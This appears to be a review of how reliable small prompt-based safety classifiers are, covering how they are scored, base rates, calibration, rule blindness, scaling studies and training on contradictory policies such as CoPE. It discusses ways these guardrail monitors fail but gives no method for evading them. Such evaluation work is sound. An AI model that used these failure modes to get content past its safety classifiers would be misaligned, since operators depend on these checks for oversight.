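# Reliability of Prompt-Based Safety Classifiers in Smaller Models Trained on Less Data

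## What a prompt-based safety classifier is and how its reliability is measured

A prompt-based safety classifier is a language model that takes a rule written in ordinary language and a piece of text, and returns a verdict on whether the text breaks the rule. The rule might forbid threats or explanations of how to make a weapon. Companies that run chatbots use such classifiers to screen what users type, what the chatbot answers, or both. These classifiers appeal to operators because they can change the rule by editing a sentence, whereas older moderation software had to be retrained on labelled examples.

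Operators usually want the classifier to be small because it adds cost and delay to every message it screens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out that a chatbot's answer may be held back until the classifier has finished checking it. A model that fits on a phone or laptop also spares users from sending private text to a server. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* gives this as a reason to use a very small model and lists compliance checks among the suitable tasks. However, a small model may not understand the rule well enough to apply it.

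### One text and one rule

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, set out the procedure in a simple form. One of their examples is the text "I'm going to hunt you down!", and the rule at issue is whether a text contains a threat. The prompt consists of the text in quotation marks, then the question "Does the above text contain a threat?", then the word "Answer:" with nothing after it. Given any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The classifier uses only two of these probabilities:

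score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

In a hypothetical example, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" a probability of 0.04, and spreads the other 0.84 over continuations that don't answer the question. The score is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75. Without the division, the score would be 0.12, which would look like a confident "No" even though the model gives "Yes" three times the probability of "No".

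In the last step, the classifier compares the score with a threshold. It flags the text at a threshold of 0.5 but lets it through at 0.8. Schick and his co-authors chose their threshold using 2,000 texts set aside for that purpose. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ratio with a threshold of 0.5.

The score also equals σ(z_yes − z_no), where the z's are the raw values from which the model computes its probabilities and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The score therefore depends only on the difference between z_yes and z_no, so a general tendency to answer "Yes" raises it even when that tendency has nothing to do with threats.

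Some classifiers instead write their verdict in words, often after a reasoning trace, which is text that works through the decision step by step. A written verdict has no threshold for the operator to adjust, but the probabilities of the verdict words can still be used as a score.

### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest option is to prompt a general model that has had no special training in safety classification, so its only guidance on the task is the rule in the prompt. Schick and his co-authors did this with GPT-2 and T5, two early families of language models, and Artificial Analysis did it with OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

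A guard model, by contrast, is a language model that developers have trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In a fixed-taxonomy guard, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, training also fixes the harm categories, which the developers do not intend users to change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people train a traditional classifier on thousands of examples labeled under a policy (a set of rules with definitions and exceptions). The classifier has to infer the policy from the labels because it is not given the policy, so a new policy requires new training.

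A policy-conditioned guard is trained to apply whatever policy its input contains. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the family of guards in *AdaGuard* (2026). In *AdaGuard*, a rule's label is defined only by the policy supplied with it, so "R2" could mean threats in one policy and medical advice in another.

The two sorts of guard overlap. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026), a paper on small Polish classifiers, notes that the developers of the original Llama Guard adapted it to other category lists by putting those lists in the prompt. A model may accept a new policy this way without much training in following one, and *SingGuard* (2026) warns that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the model's judgment will change.

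### What can shrink and what a user can still change

A classifier may be called "smaller" because it has fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), less pretraining data (the general text from which a model first learns to predict language), or less safety-tuning data (the labelled examples of safe and unsafe text it learns from later).

Smaller models are not always trained on less data. According to the model card for Google's *gemma-3-270m*, the 270-million-parameter model was trained on 6 trillion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter version on 2 trillion. Wróbel and colleagues had 6,885 labelled texts for safety-tuning models of 124 million and 443 million parameters. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) used 60,361 labelled records and another 106,978 that a larger model had scored. Parameter count can also be ambiguous, since Iris has 28.7 billion parameters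 but uses only 3.2 billion of them on any one token. When two classifiers differ in all of these respects, we cannot tell from their results which difference caused a gap between them.

Without retraining anything, the user of a prompted model or a policy-conditioned guard can still adjust the following:

- The wording of the rule. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends explicit definitions and advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". It puts the best policy length at roughly 400 to 600 tokens, on the basis of early testing.
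- The format, meaning the layout of the prompt and the form in which the model must answer.
- Worked examples. A zero-shot prompt has none and a few-shot prompt has a handful. The guide suggests four to six, close to the line between violation and non-violation.
- The length of the reasoning trace, which gpt-oss-safeguard lets users set to low, medium or high effort.
- The threshold, wherever the classifier yields a score.

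With a fixed-taxonomy guard, often only the threshold remains.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can fail by missing a violation or by flagging a harmless text. Recall is the share of violations it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

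Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. Take a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and run it on 10,000 texts, first where 1% are violations and then where half are:

| | 1% violations | 50% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations present | 100 | 5,000 |
| Violations caught | 90 | 4,500 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Precision | 15% | 95% |
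| F1 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. In the 1% case, only 90 of its 585 flags are right, because harmless texts are so much more common than violations that 5% of them far outnumber 90% of the violations. In general, precision is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of violations, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. In the 1% case, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for even half of the flags to be right.

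This problem also occurs with real prompts. Wróbel and colleagues ran several guards on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 16.5% of the harmless prompts, and fewer than 8% of its flags were correct, even by the definitions in its own taxonomy. Their own 124-million-parameter model did much better, with a false positive rate of 0.63% and a precision of about 78%. However, the study could not determine how many violations each model missed, because annotators checked only the prompts that at least one classifier had flagged. On a separate set of mostly crime-related prompts, the 124-million-parameter model caught only 56%.

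Most public test sets are closer to the right-hand column of the table. *Baszta* (2026), which describes another Polish classifier, used one test set in which 44% of the texts were harmful and another in which all of them were. It warns that the ranking of classifiers on such sets does not carry over to ordinary traffic.

All these figures also assume that the labels are correct. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent errors and judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless texts wrongly labeled as harmful, while only 3% of the apparent false alarms had wrong labels. The developers were judging their own model, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, measured recall can partly reflect annotators' mistakes.

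### Ranking, thresholds and calibration

Precision, recall and F1 describe a classifier at one threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends on neither the threshold nor how common violations are. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

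The two kinds of measure can give very different results. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on cases covered by written regulations. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, a fixed-taxonomy guard, had an AUROC of 0.908 but an F1 of only 0.158 at its own threshold. When the researchers reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs, F1 rose to 0.804. The model had ranked the cases well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A low F1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a small model can't tell violations from harmless texts.

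A high F1 can also hide poor recall at a low false positive rate. On the Iris team's own test set, the general model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly equalled Iris on users' requests, with an F1 of 88.5% against 88.8%. But when Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of the harmless requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. They attribute the drop to the scores of reasoning models, which cluster near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold removes many true violations along with the false alarms. For an operator with few human reviewers, recall at a fixed false positive rate is often more useful than F1.

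A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, prompted six general models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with items from seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident.

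A simple correction called temperature scaling divides the difference z_yes − z_no by a constant T before computing the score. The best values of T in Hu's tests ranged from 2.7, which would turn a score of 0.99 into about 0.85, to 9.0, which would turn it into about 0.62. Scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it doesn't change the order of the scores or move any score across 0.5. Fitting T also requires labelled examples, which operators may not have, as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out.

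A well-calibrated model can still be a poor classifier. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B made the opposite error, flagging 85% of the harmless items.

### Accuracy is only one part of reliability

All the measures so far concern accuracy, meaning whether verdicts and scores agree with the correct labels. If a classifier is supposed to apply a written rule, its verdict should also depend on that rule.

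Sadhu and colleagues give the example of a company that kept personal data for four hundred days when a rule required deletion within ninety. A guard correctly flags the case, but it also flags the same case after the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. They call this failure rule blindness. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely expose it, because the violating cases tend to look bad under any rule. In four of the seven public compliance benchmarks they examined, a simple model that used only the words in each case, without the policy, reached AUROCs of about 0.90 to 0.98.

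Detecting rule blindness requires changing the rule while keeping the text the same. *LPG* (2026), a paper on a policy-conditioned guard, does this by deleting from the policy only the rule that a text violates, so that the correct verdict becomes "safe", and counting how often the model's verdict changes to "safe".

A reliable classifier must also be stable, meaning that its verdict stays the same when someone rewords the rule without changing its meaning or reorders the answer options. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measures stability by the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across several versions of a prompt. This gap can understate instability, because two prompts may produce the same number of errors on entirely different texts. A stricter measure counts the individual verdicts that change between prompts.

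A stable classifier is of little use if its verdicts don't depend on the rule. A classifier that flags everything is perfectly stable, and one that ignores the rule will pass any test that only rewords it. Operators need verdicts that change when the rule's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does.

There are four main views on how a small classifier might achieve this, or whether it should try:

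- Applying a written rule takes a large, well-pretrained model, because smaller ones have not learned enough to understand the rule.
- Small models can learn to read rules, provided that developers train them on enough varied policies and examples.
- Good prompts, worked examples and reasoning can make up for a lack of size when the model is in use.
- Small classifiers should not work from written rules at all, but should learn their categories from labelled examples.

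## The view that applying a written rule takes a large, well-pretrained model

A rule in a prompt is usually short. "The text contains an identity attack" does not specify which remarks count as attacks, or how an insult differs from a joke between friends. A language model must already have that knowledge, most of which comes from pretraining. People who hold this view conclude that a small model, or one trained on too little of the right kind of text, lacks the concepts in the rule, and that a sentence or two of prompt cannot supply them.

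If this view is right, small models without special training should do little better than guess, and accuracy should rise with model size. Experiments from 2021 to 2024 found both. These results are still the main evidence for the view, though they are dated: most of the models tested had no training in following instructions, and nobody would choose them as classifiers today.

### Accuracy at different sizes

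Schick and colleagues tried their yes-or-no question on four GPT-2 models, with 117 million, 345 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and on two T5 models, with 2.8 billion and 11 billion. Their six rules covered toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. Most described the offence in a phrase, such as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language" for toxicity. The researchers took the phrases almost unchanged from the documentation of Perspective API, a toxicity classifier built by Google's Jigsaw unit.

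The models judged sentences that GPT-2 had generated. For each rule, the researchers took the 10,000 sentences that Perspective API scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest, and counted any Perspective score above 50% as a violation. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any of the six rules. The largest GPT-2 averaged 72.7% accuracy and the largest T5 averaged 87.3%. The researchers had set the threshold for the models' scores on separate texts, so the smallest model probably failed because its scores did not separate violations from harmless sentences, rather than because the threshold was badly placed.

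The test was easy because it left out the middling sentences that people would disagree about. Its labels were also rough. On a small sample, Perspective's toxicity scores correlated only 0.65 with human ratings, about the same as the 0.64 between Perspective and the largest GPT-2. The lowest-scoring sentences were probably bland in every respect, so a model that ignored the rule and only detected nastiness could have done well on all six rules.

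DeepMind's Gopher family, also from 2021, gives a cleaner test of size because its six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, were trained on the same text and for the same number of tokens. DeepMind gave the models 10,000 online comments from the public CivilComments collection, with a question much like the one Schick and colleagues used and up to 20 worked examples, half of them toxic. The smaller models ranked the comments about as well as chance, or worse, while the 280-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Here too, a badly placed threshold can't explain the small models' failure. The next largest model had 7.1 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show where in that fortyfold gap the ability appeared.

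Other tests of the Gopher family suggest that the extra parameters improved the models' grasp of tone but not their logical reasoning. Between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 60% to 83% at detecting dark humour and from 57% to 70% at identifying irony. Both skills help distinguish threats from jokes. But on a test of whether an argument follows from its premises, both models scored about 51%, roughly what guessing would get. Applying a policy with definitions and exceptions takes both a grasp of tone and logical reasoning, so gains on a one-line toxicity rule may not carry over to a long policy.

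DeepMind judged that even its 280-billion-parameter model performed well below the classifiers of the time that were trained specifically to detect toxicity. It also tended to score harmless comments about Muslims too high and toxic comments about atheists too low, although the rule in the prompt mentioned neither group.

### How small models respond to changes in the prompt

If small models lack the concept behind a rule, they should depend heavily on how the prompt describes it. Schick and colleagues tested this by changing one part of their prompt at a time.

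Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers swapped individual words in the question or had the models answer "true" or "false" instead of "Yes" or "No". Removing the quotation marks around the text lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because the marks show where "the above text" begins and ends. Removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" lowered accuracy severely for almost every model, including large ones, although the larger models were still more accurate than the smaller ones.

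The description of the rule made the clearest difference between small and large models. For toxicity, the researchers compared their usual phrase with two alternatives:

- With no definition at all, only the words "toxic language", the smaller models fell to chance. The bigger ones still worked reasonably well.
- With "offensive, abusive or hateful language", the smaller models improved on their usual results. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 did about equally well with every description, and both T5 models did worse with this one than with the usual phrase.

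Schick and colleagues concluded from the first result that small models do not come to understand toxicity well enough in pretraining. The second result complicates this, because small models that improve when the prompt says "abusive" instead of "disrespectful" must have learned something about abuse. They may have lacked the link between that knowledge and the word "toxic".

The damage from removing two labels suggests that models can also have difficulty recognising the prompt as a question to answer. Size alone did not prevent this. *OPT* (2022) reports that Meta's 175-billion-parameter model did not work well with direct instructions or questions, and tended to continue them as if they opened a dialogue instead of carrying them out. GPT-2, T5 and Gopher had no training in following instructions either (for T5, the researchers deliberately chose a version without any further training).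 These experiments can't show whether a 117-million-parameter model that fails on such a prompt lacks the concept of a threat or has the concept but fails to answer the question.

### Twenty-one propositions and four sizes

Toxicity is a poor stand-in for written rules in general, because a classifier can often detect it from a few ugly words. In a test described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers asked language models whether a chatbot's own behaviour was harmful in 254 conversations where people had tried to provoke it. The people's messages were typically harmful whatever the chatbot did, so a model that reacted to ugly words anywhere in the conversation would often wrongly judge the chatbot harmful because of what the person had said. The researchers thought this might have made the task harder for small models.

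A later experiment at OpenAI comes closer to applying a policy. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used a language model to grade chatbot responses. They broke their policy into 21 narrow propositions, such as that the response contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. The prompt for each proposition described the policy and gave a few worked examples, and the grader had to answer yes or no. They preferred narrow propositions because they had seen models judge these more accurately than a whole policy at once.

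The right answer for a given response varies across the 21 propositions. A model can't tell whether a response contains an apology from a general impression that the response is bad. High accuracy across all 21 is therefore better evidence that a model is applying a written rule than high accuracy on toxicity is.

The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and tested graders of four sizes. The last three columns of this table are for a second measure, explained below.

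| Grader | Training compute, relative to Large | Mean accuracy | Ranking errors, outright refusals | Ranking errors, gentle refusals | Ranking errors, requests to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Mu and colleagues describe Large as comparable in size to GPT-4 but trained on a much reduced mix of data. They give the other sizes only as approximate shares of Large's "effective compute", which doesn't determine their parameter counts. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so Medium, at 0.5%, could have 200 times fewer parameters than Large and the same number of tokens, or about 14 times fewer of each. XSmall could have 100,000 times fewer parameters and the same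 number of tokens, or about 316 times fewer of each.

XSmall's 43.8% looks worse than guessing, and the paper does not explain it. The results for single propositions suggest a reason:

| Proposition | XSmall | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening language | 2.9% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| Disallowed content | 7.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| Inability to comply | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
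| Content beyond a brief refusal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |

In each row, the figures for XSmall and Small add up to about 100%. The same is true, to within about two points, of 14 of the 21 propositions. This would happen if one grader gave nearly the same answer to every response and the other gave the opposite answer. Suppose 3% of responses contain a threat. Without detecting anything, a grader that always answers yes is right 3% of the time, and one that always answers no is right 97% of the time.

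A grader that gives the same answer to every response can also score below 50% on average. With a cut-off chosen separately for each proposition, any grader could always reach 50% on these responses by giving the more common answer every time. XSmall's score is therefore a sign that it leaned strongly towards one answer, and is little evidence of how well its probabilities ranked the responses.

The same reasoning makes the middle sizes less impressive. If the two smallest graders did give nearly fixed answers on those 14 propositions, always choosing the more common answer would have averaged about 73% on them. Medium averaged 68% and Large 93%. On this reading, only the largest grader clearly applied the propositions, even though the averages rose steadily with size from 43.8% to 93.6%. That supports the view more strongly than the averages do. However, the results may overstate Large's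 advantage, because the researchers tuned the prompts by hand on the same set of labelled responses, and the prompts may suit Large best since it was the grader in their main experiments.

The small graders look more capable when measured by ranking errors. Mu and colleagues combined each grader's yes-or-no probabilities in a weighted sum, with the weights fitted so that ideal responses would score above flawed ones. They added this sum to the score of another model that judged only helpfulness, then counted how often a flawed response still beat the ideal one. With XSmall as the grader, this happened in only 5.2% of comparisons for requests that the chatbot should refuse outright. The helpfulness score alone did not separate good refusals from bad ones, so most of the information must have come from XSmall. Its probabilities evidently varied in a way that helped rank the responses, even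 though nearly all of them may have fallen on the same side of the cut-off.

XSmall still made errors in nearly a third of comparisons on requests that the chatbot should answer. The method also no longer relied on prompting alone, because fitting the weights required thousands of synthetic responses whose correct order was known. Even so, the result weakens the claim that the smallest model had learned nothing relevant.

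*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) also reports a jump in performance at large model sizes. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters, to score chatbot responses for problematic traits. The 52-billion-parameter model detected simpler traits, such as a desire for power, reasonably well. For subtler traits, the researchers saw a "phase transition" between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, and they concluded that detecting such traits requires more capable models. These models learned the traits in training rather than from a prompt, so the result suggests that some concepts are hard for small models however they are taught. The jump may occur at a different size in models developed since 2023.

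### What the pretraining text contains

The view also requires good pretraining, which can differ greatly between two models of equal size. *OPT* compares how well Meta's 175-billion-parameter model and OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci, which is the same size, detect racist or sexist statements. With no worked examples, Meta's model had an F1 of 0.667 and GPT-3 had 0.628. With a few examples and a yes-or-no answer, Meta's model had 0.759 and GPT-3 had 0.354. The researchers suggested that Meta's model benefited from the large amount of unmoderated social media discussion in its pretraining data. They also thought OpenAI might have added safety controls to the version of GPT-3 they could access.

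*GLM-130B* (2022) then reported better results than either on the same test, with a model of only 130 billion parameters. Its developers attributed this to text from online forums, and possibly to the instruction tasks they had mixed into pretraining. Neither paper tested its explanation, but the comparisons show that parameter count was a poor predictor of the results.

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of the pretraining text's content from the effect of its amount. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless language and tested how well it identified toxicity.

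Removing toxic documents from pretraining made the models worse at this. Removing the least toxic documents instead gave the best results on every test set. Removing low-quality documents raised performance by about 2%, and results were still improving after more than half the corpus was gone. The researchers also tried leaving out one source at a time. Performance fell by 1.3% without books and by 1.5% without OpenWeb, a collection of web pages, although each made up only about 7% of the text. Leaving out academic writing, about 13% of the text, made no difference.

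In these experiments, the content of a model's pretraining data mattered more than the amount. The differences are small, but every model could also learn what toxicity is during fine-tuning. The same gaps in pretraining data might have a larger effect on a model that relies only on a prompt.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested prompted models directly. They trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from scratch on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum they chose as a source of almost wholly toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant, raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, and trained each mixture twice with different random seeds. They then gave each model four worked examples and prompted it for a yes or no on whether a text was toxic.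 The texts came from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups, and human annotators had rated their toxicity.

Detection improved consistently as the share of 4chan posts rose, but general knowledge barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, models compared at equal numbers of training tokens scored 31.2% with no toxic text and 32.8% with 20% toxic text. The gain in detection therefore seems to be specific to toxicity.

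Even this experiment does not fully separate the amount of training text from its content. The researchers added 4chan posts to a fixed quantity of C4, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, and the models with the most toxic text had also trained on 28% more text. The comparison at equal token counts covered MMLU but not toxicity detection. The experiment therefore does not prove that content explains the results, but content is still the likelier explanation, because Longpre and colleagues found that removing text could help or hurt depending on what it was.

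### Why missing text might blur a concept

Li and colleagues explain their result by the way in which networks store concepts. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of a network's internal activations. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, and the signal for one concept then looks partly like the signal for another. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

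E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all j ≠ i

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so E_i is 0 when there is no overlap and 1 when two concepts share the same line. With N concepts in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the most entangled concept must have an overlap of at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

The researchers built a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43, and made some concepts rare in the training data. The rare concepts were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added data about them. By analogy, a model pretrained on clean text would store toxicity in a direction it shares with more common, unrelated concepts.

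The formula also gives a reason to expect model size to matter. With 8 dimensions instead of 4, the minimum overlap for 12 concepts falls to 0.21. Larger models usually have more dimensions and so need less overlap. This reason is only suggestive, since nobody knows how many concepts a real language model stores.

Li and colleagues looked for the effect in OLMo-1B by training probes, which are simple classifiers that predict toxicity from the activations of a single component. On average, probes on the model trained with 25% toxic text were 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points more accurate than probes on the model trained with none, which used only C4. The researchers put more weight on the best components, and the model trained with toxic text had more of these. Still, the average gain is modest, and most of the information the probes could find was already present in the model trained on C4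 alone.

Clean pretraining text may make a model worse at recognizing toxicity, but T5 is another reason not to overstate this effect. Its developers pretrained it on C4, from which they had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Yet the 11-billion-parameter T5 detected toxicity more accurately than any other model that Schick and colleagues tested.

Which pretraining content helps presumably depends on the rule. Abusive forum posts may help a model recognise slurs, but there is no reason to think they would help with a rule about medical advice or the storage of personal data. The experiments on pretraining content have all used toxicity or hate speech, so it is unknown how far their findings extend to other rules.

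### Separating parameters from everything else

Most of the evidence for the view comes from comparisons in which several things change at once:

| Comparison | Parameters | Pretraining | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117M to 1.5B | Vary | Same corpus | None |
| GPT-2 against T5 | Vary | Different corpora and training methods | None |
| Gopher, 44M to 280B | Vary | Same text and number of tokens | None |
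| Graders of Mu and colleagues | Not given | Compute varies 100,000-fold | Tuned for helpfulness |
| Meta's 175B model against GPT-3 | Same | Different text | Possible safety controls on GPT-3 |
| OLMo-1B | Same | Same clean text; toxic text and total tokens vary | None |

In the experiment by Schick and colleagues, for instance, the rise from 72.7% to 87.3% also involved a change of model family, from GPT-2 to T5. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, whereas T5 can use the words on both sides of a given point. That difference or the difference in training data could account for part of the gain.

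The Gopher comparison best isolates the effect of parameter count, and its result favours the view. The small models were trained on the same amount of text as the large one, so a shortage of data can't explain why they did worse. But the comparison doesn't show whether a small model could catch up if it were trained on much more text than the large one, as developers now train small models. Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, for example, was trained on about 80 times as many tokens as the largest OLMo-1B mixture contained. Developers also now routinely train small models to follow instructions, which removes one of the two possible causes of failure in the older experiments.

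No study appears to vary parameters and pretraining tokens separately and then test the models on written safety rules. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) has part of the necessary design, since it varies model size, the number of training steps and the size of the text pool, but it examines when filtering helps pretraining in general. It finds evidence that with enough compute, no existing filter is likely to beat training on unfiltered web pages. If developers act on this finding, they may train their largest models on unfiltered text and keep filtering for smaller ones, which would make the effects of size and content even harder to separate.

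The missing experiment is to train models of several sizes on several amounts of the same text, give them all the same instruction training, and test each one on a range of rules. Using the copies that developers save at intervals during pretraining could keep much of this inexpensive, since each copy is the same size as the final model but has trained on less text. Without such a test, an operator whose 1-billion-parameter classifier misapplies a rule can't tell from the published results whether to look for a larger model or one of the same size with more pretraining.

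## The view that small models can be trained to read rules

Most of the small models in the experiments of 2021 to 2024 had never been trained to apply a rule. People who hold the more hopeful view think this explains much of the models' failure. They expect a small model to learn the skill from enough examples of the right kind.

Ordinary safety data is poorly suited to training a model to read rules. If every threat in the data has the label "violation", the model can learn to recognise threats and ignore the policy. The remedy is to pair each text with some policies that it violates and others that it doesn't. If a text violates a share q of the policies paired with it, a model that ignores the policy must give the same verdict every time, so it can be right in at most max(q, 1 − q) of the cases. When q is one half, this is no better than chance.

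### Policies that contradict each other

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, call this contradictory example training. Their model, also named CoPE, has 9 billion parameters. It takes a policy and a text and answers with a single digit, 1 or 0. A small hypothetical set of examples about hate speech shows how the method works:

- Policy A forbids insults and threats against any nationality, religion or occupation.
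- Policy B forbids only threats, against the same groups.
- Policy C is policy A with the word "nationality" deleted.

| Text | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruritanians are lazy." | Violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Let's beat up some Ruritanians tonight." | Violation | Violation | Allowed |
| "Teachers are lazy." | Violation | Allowed | Violation |

A model that ignores the policy can get at most six of the nine labels right. A model that responds only to how strict each policy is might flag everything under A and only the nastiest text under B and C, and get seven right. Its two errors would be under policy C, which allows the threat but forbids the mild insult to teachers. To get all nine right, the model has to use the list of groups in each policy. The training needs policies that are clear and that disagree, so it doesn't matter that policy C would be foolish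 for a real website.

CoPE's training data contains both kinds of difference. It covers seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and incivility. For each, Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderately strict "seed" policy and four variants, ranging from very permissive to very strict, and worded all five differently. In some subjects they made three to five further versions of each policy by deleting a subcategory or definition and leaving the other words unchanged, as in policy C. One seed could produce 15 to 25 policies, each with its own labels for the same texts.

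### Getting clear policies and enough labels

Contradictory training fails if the policies are vague. Under a rule against "offensive content", a model could rely on its general sense of what people find offensive and usually be right. The researchers therefore wanted policies that would lead any careful reader to the same verdict. They also wanted labels for many texts without having to read them all. Their procedure, which they call binocular labelling, examines each text through two wordings of one policy:

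1. The researchers draft a policy by hand.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and the researchers tidy up the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels a set of texts under the rewritten policy and then again under the original.
4. People review only the texts on which the two labels differ, and correct the wrong ones.
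5. The researchers revise the policy to remove whatever caused the differences, then repeat the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

A difference between the two labels is a good sign that the wording is ambiguous, but agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. If SafetyKit misreads both wordings in the same way, the labels match, nobody reviews the text, and CoPE learns the misreading.

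The need for clarity also limits which rules the method can teach. The researchers left out any rule that depends on whether a claim is true or on what its author intended, and they used only English.

### CoPE's scores

The researchers trained CoPE by adding a small set of adjustable weights to Google's Gemma 2 9B. They compared it with GPT-4o, a far larger general model, and Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of about CoPE's size that was not trained for the task. The table gives F1 scores.

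| Test | CoPE (9B) | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 73% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset (Ethos) | 84% | 84% | 74% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% |

Llama caught 87% to 96% of the violations, but only 33% to 62% of its flags were right. CoPE beat it by 10 to 41 points, which seems to show that training can help a small model a lot. However, CoPE started from Gemma, and the paper has no score for Gemma without the training, so some of the gap may come from the starting model. The researchers also didn't train a second copy of Gemma on the same texts with only one policy each, so it is unclear how much the contradictions contributed.

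The researchers held back some texts and some versions of the policies for their own test sets, so CoPE could not have memorised the answers. But the held-back policies came from the same seeds as the training policies and had the same format. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect CoPE to follow any policy that lies between the most permissive and the strictest ones in its training, and their test measures this. The test can't show whether CoPE would follow a rule on an eighth subject, such as medical advice.

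The labels may also have favoured CoPE. Its training and test labels came from the same tool and the same people, so CoPE could learn how they handled borderline cases, while GPT-4o had only the policy. This matters most for harassment, where all of GPT-4o's flags were right but it caught only 17% of the violations. GPT-4o may have applied the policies too narrowly, or the labels may have covered conduct that the policies did not clearly forbid. CoPE's 73% on harassment was its worst result, and the researchers could not tell whether the data was inconsistent or the subject was hard.

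CoPE only tied with GPT-4o on Ethos, the one test with labels from outside the project. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which the researchers class as having fixed taxonomies, scored 83% and 82% on it. CoPE's practical advantage over these two models is that users can change its policy, but Ethos doesn't test that.

### One text, two questions

*Shieldstral* applies the same principle on a much larger scale, with short questions in place of long policies. The model has 3 billion parameters and comes from the French company Mistral. Its input has three fields:

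- The instruction describes the task and how strict to be.
- The query states the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?"
- The document is the text or image to judge.

This format let the developers combine public datasets whose categories don't match, because any label can become the answer to a question. They also drew the wording of instructions and questions at random from a pool of paraphrases so that the model would not depend on one phrasing.

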